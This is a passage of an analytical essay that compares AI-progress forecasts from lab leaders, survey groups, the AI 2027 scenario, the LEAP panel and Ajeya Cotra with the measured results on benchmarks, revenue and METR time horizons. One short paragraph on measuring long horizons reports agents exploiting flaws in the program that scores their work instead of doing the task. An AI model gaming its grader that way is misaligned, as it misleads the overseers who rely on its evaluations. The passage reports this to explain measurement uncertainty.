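An average delay also has to leave out any claim that has not yet come true, because nobody can know its delay. For the claims that have come true on some reading, which are Amodei's and the last two in the table, the average is a little over nine months. That makes leaders seem remarkably prompt, partly because it excludes Musk, who was so wrong that his delay cannot yet be measured.

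Todd's rule seems reasonable for short forecasts about what a lab's own systems will be able to do. The claims here don't support extending it to changes in the wider economy.

### Predictions from a fixed list

The *State of AI Report* has published a list of predictions every year since 2018 and grades everything on it, which avoids choosing claims after the fact. Its *AI predictions for 2027* shows 69 graded forecasts, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

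Selecting only some forecasts can greatly change the apparent success rate. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes 11 of its forecasts, ten of them hits and one a partial hit. Counting the partial hit as half, the success rate for those 11 is 95%. The page also gives the full count, which lists of executives' successes and failures seldom can, because nobody has a complete record of their predictions.

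The report's writers grade themselves, and some of their hits look generous:

- They predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth as many weights. The model they credited scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about a fifth as many.
- They predicted that a song made by AI would reach the top ten of a major chart. One of the two songs they cited had reached number 27 in Germany. They said the other "already did this", which would mean that the prediction described something that had happened before.
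- They predicted that a large AI company would buy or build a company that makes chips for running AI models. They counted reports that Altman was raising money and that big technology firms were designing their own chips, after broadening the wording to "acquires or builds".

If all three were misses, the success rate would fall from 48% to 43%. Self-grading therefore affected the rate, but much less than the choice of forecasts did.

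The report's record is not a fair standard for lab leaders, because most of its forecasts concern investment, regulation and other matters rather than AI ability. In the research category, which is closer to the leaders' claims, its writers recorded ten hits, three partial hits and five misses. They also gave no probabilities, so it is unclear whether their 48% success rate is good given how difficult the forecasts were.

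Their most recent graded list, from 2025, did worst, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. In one of the misses, they had expected a major retailer to make more than 5% of its online sales through purchases by AI agents, but they found no evidence that any had.

Some of their forecasts for 2027 will be much easier to grade than others. One consists only of the words "AGI 2027". Another is that an autonomous AI team that chooses its own agenda will do better at model research than a human-led team with the same time and computing power. That would be a good test of the AI researcher OpenAI has promised for 2028, if there were an agreed measure of "better".

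### Exaggeration or early knowledge

The first reason to suspect lab leaders of exaggerating is their commercial motive. Intelligibberish calls their predictions marketing. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites studies in which investors rewarded companies that claimed a connection to AI but had little real one, though lab leaders are in a different position because their companies do build AI.

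The timing of the claims also fits this explanation. Anthropic had released its coding agent, Claude Code, about two weeks before Amodei spoke of AI writing 90% of code. Altman and Pachocki announced the research intern in the livestream where Altman also disclosed commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure. A company that needs that much money has a strong reason to promise large results soon. But a leader who sincerely expected rapid progress would also launch products and build data centres, so timing alone is not enough to choose between the two explanations.

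The opposing view is that leaders sound extreme because they know about progress before others do. Altman's prediction about novel insights supports this, as does the research intern prediction if one accepts OpenAI's measurements. Todd's comparison also supports it, since he found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated progress by more than company leaders overestimated it.

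In the October 2025 livestream, Altman said OpenAI had no complete internal system much more advanced than those it had released. If that was true, the early knowledge he and Pachocki relied on came from partial results and plans for future training.

Pachocki's behaviour is hard to explain as salesmanship alone. On the day OpenAI announced the intern, he published an essay hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards. According to Kahn, he also wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of control well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Customers and investors do not usually want to hear that a product's maker should slow down, although warnings can make the product sound impressive.

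The claims fit a mixture of the two explanations. Altman and Amodei were fairly accurate about what their own systems could soon do. They were worse at predicting how quickly other people would change the way they work, and both erred in the direction that suited their companies. Amodei may have generalised from Anthropic's programmers, who were among the first to use its tools. Musk's claim shows little sign of special knowledge, because nothing his company or any other released by the deadline came close to fulfilling it.

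### Altman on the end of 2027

On 1 December 2026 Altman spoke at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, which was announcing a larger partnership with OpenAI. He said progress had accelerated in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he predicted that by the end of 2027 "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed".

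In this version, the prediction is about people's expectations at the end of 2027. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) places the date differently in its transcription, so that it could refer to what people expect AI to do by then. On either reading, a frightening accident or a clever advertisement could change expectations without any improvement in AI.

Researchers could test the first version by asking people this month which of 50 tasks they expect AI to do within a year, and asking them again in December 2027. But Altman didn't indicate how many answers would have to differ for expectations to have "totally changed". If 20 of the 50 did, he could call that a dramatic shift, even though a critic could object that most answers had stayed the same.

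He also said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. That would make them smarter than any human, so the claim is at least as strong as Musk's from 2024. He set no date for it other than the models' release, and he gave no way to test it.

A forecaster could grade only the expected acceleration, by choosing a measure now and comparing its rise during 2027 with its rise during 2026. An ordinary benchmark would be a poor choice because it could saturate before the end of the year. A time horizon would avoid that problem if the testers had enough long tasks. If it doubled every four months in 2026, for example, it would have to double faster than that on average in 2027 for Altman to be right.

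## Forecasters' predictions for 2025 and their results

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey of predictions for 2025 with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Its questions had numbers, a deadline and resolution criteria, unlike Altman's claim in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year.

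The organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, on their mailing list and among people they knew, so they mostly reached people who already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed that same December, the median date for such machines was 2042.

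### Five benchmarks

Each respondent gave a median estimate of the best score any AI system would reach by 31 December 2025. The survey's forecast is the median of those estimates.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems, with 1 as the score of an expert's reference solution | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
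| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real programming problems from public Python projects | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

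In every row, the forecast was closer to the result than the starting score was, so the group beat the "no change" baseline. The margin on SWE-bench Verified was narrow if the starting score is taken as 71.7%. FrontierMath was only weeks old when the survey opened, so it had no trend to compare the forecast with.

The match on RE-Bench is less certain than it looks because the result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven problems. They probably did not notice this limit, although the organisers had supplied the figures.

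Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from about six points to nearly 13. However, a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them depend on live web pages. The forecasters were therefore predicting scores on a somewhat different test from the one that decided the question.

### The misses on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

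The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some had called the tasks hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publicising high scores, because a model that does well in hacking competitions attracts scrutiny.

The organisers had also given respondents an outdated starting score. They listed 35%, for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The median forecast was 27 points above 35%. Adding the same 27 points to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

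The 82% result departs slightly from the rules, which specified all 40 tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took part in the survey, notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had recreated only 39 of them, and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. If the missing task counts as a failure, the score falls to 80%.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Respondents argued that programming suits reasoning models and that companies tune their models for this test because they advertise the scores. Some predicted about 90% because benchmark scores tend to rise quickly through the middle of the range and level off near the top. Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that scores had stopped at 81%.

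The models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined to score 88%. Faulty problems could explain this ceiling. The reviewer doubted that explanation because other analyses estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty, but it would be much more plausible if the share were higher.

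Respondents also disagreed about the starting score. The organisers first listed 55%, and some people kept using it after OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count o3's score, which they said came from the best of five attempts. A working programmer cannot use hidden tests to pick the best attempt. The highest score they accepted that December was 62%, so anyone who started from 71.7% was about ten points too high, which is more than the eventual miss.

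### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecast

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 forecasters in the final ranking answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The second group knew that the best reported score on FrontierMath had risen from 2% to 24%.

Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, which puts the two medians near 11% and 51%. The first was already wrong by the end of December 2024, a year before the deadline. The combined median of 40% fell between them, and it was close to the actual score of 40.7% partly because of how many people happened to answer in each period, so it is weak evidence that anyone knew where the score would end up.

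The later group also started from OpenAI's own figure of 24%, but o3 never scored above 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, which decided the question. Part of the group's apparent overestimate may therefore come from a starting score that was too high.

Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar mistake, though he had more time to think. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. He now thinks he gave o3's jump too much weight and that the levels poorly predicted which problems a model could solve. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

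Answering late helped forecasters' rankings slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project, ranked 41st overall and eighth among those who answered before o3. So 33 of the top 41 answered after o3, whereas about 27 would be expected if timing had made no difference.

The forecasters' ranges are better evidence of skill than the FrontierMath median. For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 respondents gave a usable 80% interval. The result fell inside 87% of the intervals for each of RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average is 81%, almost exactly the 80% that good calibration requires. But the respondents were all predicting the same five scores, so this tests their calibration on only five related outcomes.

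### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

Forecasters' largest miss was on AI company revenue. The organisers asked them to predict the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result.

The forecast was too low partly because its starting figure was too low. The organisers gave a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The $16 billion forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from the organisers' figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, reducing the error by roughly two-fifths. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew nearly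 fivefold.

Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, which is much lower when sales are rising fast. Epoch AI found little sign of this. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. The others were too vague to tell.

Forecasters also answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise the danger level it assigned to its own models. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules.

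| Area and change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | None |

The persuasion question has no outcome. It depended on OpenAI's own reporting, and OpenAI stopped reporting on persuasion when it removed the category from the framework in April 2025. The company said it would deal with persuasion through other means, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

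Because the same revision changed how OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Binksmith and colleagues expected in May 2025 to mark the question on those risks ambiguous, but it eventually resolved "yes". Many respondents had argued that it would be hard for models to develop new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they were right. But they also did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Such help was enough to meet the old definition, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 provided it.

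With this "yes" included, the medians for the three resolved questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Without it the average is 0.14. The group's apparent skill on these questions therefore depends on one decision by the organisers.

Respondents also expected 2% of Americans in Gallup polls to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. The "no change" baseline would have been much more accurate.

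### Ajeya Cotra's own grades

Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and still finished third. In her review she says she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue. She overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 soon beat the scores she had based her forecast on. She also expected more public concern than there was.

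Her revenue forecast was about $17 billion. She first blamed a misreading, because she had thought the question was about total revenue for 2025, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised that she had probably just multiplied the organisers' starting figure by the growth she expected, so the misreading would have made no difference. Her forecast implied almost fourfold growth. From a baseline of $6.4 billion, that growth would give about $24 billion, which she says would have been only somewhat too pessimistic.

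Cotra felt she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, expecting too little progress on benchmarks and too much practical use. She can't check this because she had not written down clear predictions.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Some of the same people also wrote a forecast as a story. In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but the scenario was somewhat faster than their median forecasts.

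The scenario included numerical predictions for 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares them with what happened. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, estimated a pace multiplier for each prediction. A value of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

In the scenario, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is a third of the predicted pace on a simple count of months.

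OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. This was an overestimate, as in the AI Digest survey.

Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer measure of the prediction readers saw in 2025, while the 1.04 figure is more informative about the model behind it.

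One multiplier was low partly because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI tools had sped up the software side of AI research in early 2025. Later that year, METR published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its original estimate, made before the trial was published, had been too high. After the correction, its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

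Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The graders stretched the rest of the scenario's timetable to match. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, and dividing 33 by 0.65 gives about 51 months, or mid-2029. They then moved the date to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before.

#### What the average hides

To get the 65% figure, the graders first combined the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combined the categories. This method gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. Without grouping by category, the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%.

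The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Suppose, for illustration, that those seven all had a multiplier of 0.95 and the other eight averaged 0.575. The mean of all 15 would be 0.75. If the other eight formed four categories that each averaged 0.575, the mean of the five categories would be 0.65.

The graders preferred categories because they consider computing power less informative than direct signs of what AI can do. This seems reasonable, and they chose the method that gave the scenario the lower grade.

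The graders also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, but these are easier to satisfy. The scenario correctly predicted that AI assistants would be able to order food but would struggle to attract users. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the graders estimated the real lead at two months or less. They acknowledged that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published the scenario.

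#### The later revisions

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%, based on preliminary data, in a note added to their grading. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. If the timetable is stretched in the same way, the scenario would end between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

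Progress may have sped up between February and August, but the difference between 65% and 70–90% can't be used to measure any acceleration, because the graders also changed what they were measuring. They added data from 2026 and removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified that had fallen far short.

In November the same group reached a much more dramatic conclusion by estimating how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. This speed-up could be ahead of the scenario while AI capabilities are still behind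 it overall, because capabilities reflect all the progress since April 2025 rather than just the current rate.

The estimate surprised the forecasters too. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

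The forecasters now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of that happening in 2027 slightly below 50%.

### Why these forecasts were closer

Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated the June 2022 MATH score by almost 38 points, while none of the five median benchmark forecasts for 2025 was off by more than 20. The 2022 deadline was less than a year away when the forecasting began, so a short horizon does not explain the difference.

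The timing of new methods probably explains more. Minerva's techniques raised the MATH score after Steinhardt's forecasters had answered. The comparable surprise for 2025, o3, arrived while the survey was still open, so two-thirds of the ranked forecasters could take it into account. Those who answered before o3 arrived were off by about 30 points on FrontierMath, not much better than the MATH forecasters.

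Forecasters in late 2024 had also seen several earlier predictions prove too low, and many already believed that progress would be fast. If that belief had made their forecasts more accurate, the respondents who expected human-level machines soonest should have done best. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected them after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly better than those who expected them earlier, though the difference could easily be chance. Nine-tenths of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey included too few real sceptics for a strong test.

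The results cannot separate the effects of experience, optimism and a lucky year, because the contests used different people and benchmarks, and this group had answered only once. A person who always expects rapid progress will look skilled in a year of rapid progress, just as superforecasters looked skilled on climate technology because they expected little change. To distinguish skill from optimism, organisers would need forecasts from the same people over several years, including at least one year of disappointing AI progress.

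## Forecasters' predictions for 2026 and the dispute over what benchmarks show

Most forecasts for 2026 are still unresolved as of 4 December, but results have already exceeded several of them. Some forecasts concern METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. Unlike a test score, which cannot exceed 100%, a time horizon has no maximum, so forecasters can extend its trend for as long as it seems believable.

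### How a trend becomes a forecast

The simplest method takes the latest horizon and assumes that it will keep doubling at the same rate. If the horizon is *h* today and doubles every *D* days, then after *T* days it will be

*h* × 2^(*T*/*D*)

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025, had the longest time horizon METR had measured. METR had first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate. In January, METR revised its tasks and raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes.

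The doubling time is harder to choose. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the pace might have increased since 2024. With its revised tasks, METR (2026) calculated three doubling times, each for a trend starting in a different year.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
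|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.0 | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.1 | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.5 | 124 hours |

The choice of starting year for the trend changes each forecast almost sixfold, whereas a 10% error in the starting value would change it by only 10%. A long trend uses more data, but much of it predates reasoning models. With a short trend, a few good months may look like a lasting change. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. It did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so the longest trend combines old estimates with new ones.

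On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra made a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she extended the long trend from the earlier figure of 4 hours 49 minutes, which gave a little under 20 hours, and then added a few hours in case the recent pace continued. From the same starting point, the trend since 2023 gives 41 hours and the trend since 2024 gives 112. She therefore put only about a 20% chance on progress matching or beating the trend since 2023.

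Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Even the fastest of the three trends had implied less than 10 hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report by The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra is well above Cotra's median and roughly at the top of her range. For the day of Astra's release in September, the trend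 since 2023 gave 24 hours and the trend since 2024 gave 49.

The comparison is rough because the figures are second-hand and METR has added new tasks. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks to measure a time horizon of even 24 hours, but she did not say which set of tasks should be used to judge her forecast. OpenAI has released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the year's longest time horizon may not have been measured yet.

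### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has collected regular forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. At its launch the panel had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists and people working in the AI industry or on AI policy. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so few panellists can have seen unreleased models.

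| Forecast for the end of 2026 | When the panel answered | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 2025 | below 32% for most | 40.7% by the end of 2025 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |

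The 32% forecast for FrontierMath was Todd's own, made in August 2025 as a member of the panel. He says it was higher than most. The best score passed 32% within about four months, a year before the deadline. Only 23% of the experts, and 6% of the public, had expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030.

#### Five problems or eight

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems, and its problem set changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, just after its survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, the score the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. Todd says the best score reached 53% by the end of 2025.

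A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five (33%). On a set of that size, 53% would be eight problems, only three more, and the experts' 14% about two. Todd's figure may come from different problems, a later model or a more generous harness. Chance could also explain some of the gap, because a system that solves a third of such problems on average would solve at least eight of a random 15 about 9% of the time.

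The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but the test is too small to show by how much. The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved five times as many problems as any earlier model, but only two more than those four combined.

#### The 80% time horizon

The panel's forecasts for the 80% horizon were closer, partly because the panel made them later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 1.5 hours as the longest 80% horizon when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median with almost eight months left in the year, and a horizon about 13% longer would exceed the other two medians.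 Todd, who had predicted 6 hours, thinks he is on track.

The experts' short-term and long-term forecasts are hard to reconcile unless they expected progress to slow soon after 2026. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037.

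#### A disputed question about scenarios

One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panellists would then choose each as the best match. Critics thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. A researcher behind the survey, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so people who expected less progress could still choose "slow".

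The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer, while seeing no chance of a majority choosing it. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised the report to give the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

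### Cotra's ten tasks

In January Cotra also chose ten practical tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. She graded them on 13 August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Grade | Harder task (20%) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
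| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
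| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

The olympiad result was the clearest. In 2025, the AI systems that reached gold-medal level all failed on the sixth problem. At the 2026 competition, held in Shanghai in July, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42.

Whether AI has done the harder mathematics task depends on what "write a paper" means. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that software could check, and Cotra was ready to say that her forecast had been wrong. But several people told her that agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. She decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics. Proofs published since then strengthen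 that view, but the objection about explanation still stands, because mathematicians found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof almost unreadable.

The forecast about a child's party is hard to grade for a different reason. Agents seem able to do every part of the job, from sending invitations to ordering a cake, but Cotra knew of no public example of one doing all of it, perhaps because nobody had bothered to pay for an agent and set it up. She thought a wedding was far beyond them because small failures of reliability and judgement would add up over such a large project. She also expected that she would have heard of a success, since there is an obvious market for AI wedding planning.

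Cotra left much of the grading to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a weakness in an assessment of AI's abilities. The models disagreed about the party. Fable thought an agent had probably organised one somewhere without anyone reporting it, but Sol doubted this. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view.

She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but this was an impression rather than a calculation, and the grades support it only weakly. She had expected AI to manage four of the easier tasks by December, and it had managed two or three by August, which is not far ahead of that pace. If AI does all five easier tasks by the deadline and the mathematics paper counts, her average Brier score will be 0.10. If the party and the video fail, it will be 0.22. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities would expect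 0.16.

### Measuring horizons longer than a day

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length beyond them, where METR has no results to check the estimate against.

METR was reaching this limit when Cotra made her forecast. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks it originally used to estimate time horizons had taken people eight hours or less. The revised set included 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from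 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell from such a wide interval whether progress had really accelerated in early 2026. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it publishes its estimates, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Cheating makes the problem worse. An agent may, for example, find the program that scores its work and exploit a flaw in it instead of doing the task. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts. The first figure is less than half of Cotra's median, and the second is almost three times that median. A forecaster who judged the model's ability correctly could still have been wrong by a factor of 25 by assuming a different scoring rule.

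Adding longer tasks, as METR did in November, removes part of the difficulty. But Cotra doubts that time horizons still work as a measure once tasks take several weeks. Most month-long projects consist of smaller jobs, unlike fixing one small bug, which ten people can't usefully split between them. She compares these projects to an elementary mathematics test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks. If most long projects are like that, an agent that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to keep a project of any length going. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

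### Todd's case that nearly everyone was too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that every group except company leaders had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less.

His evidence includes revenue as well as test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue too, although it predicted faster progress overall than occurred. In its scenario, the leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $110 billion in December, so she may have underestimated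 revenue for a second year. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies could be too high.

Todd attributes his errors to the same choice between trends that Cotra faced. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. For the time horizon at the end of 2026, the midpoint between the slowest and fastest trends, counted in doublings, would be about 52 hours. If the fast trend held, that forecast would be less than half the true value.

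"Almost everyone" is too strong, however, because the combined forecast in the AI Digest survey was about right on benchmarks for 2025, as the AI Futures Project notes. Half of that survey's respondents expected human-level machines by 2030, while the median LEAP expert's date for AGI is 2050, if it arrives this century. The most accurate large group on benchmarks was therefore one that already expected fast progress. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

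### Naam's case that benchmarks mislead

In November the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters had been predicting the wrong thing. He accepts that many of them predicted benchmark results well, but he thinks those results greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He bases this on figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. He calculates that agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

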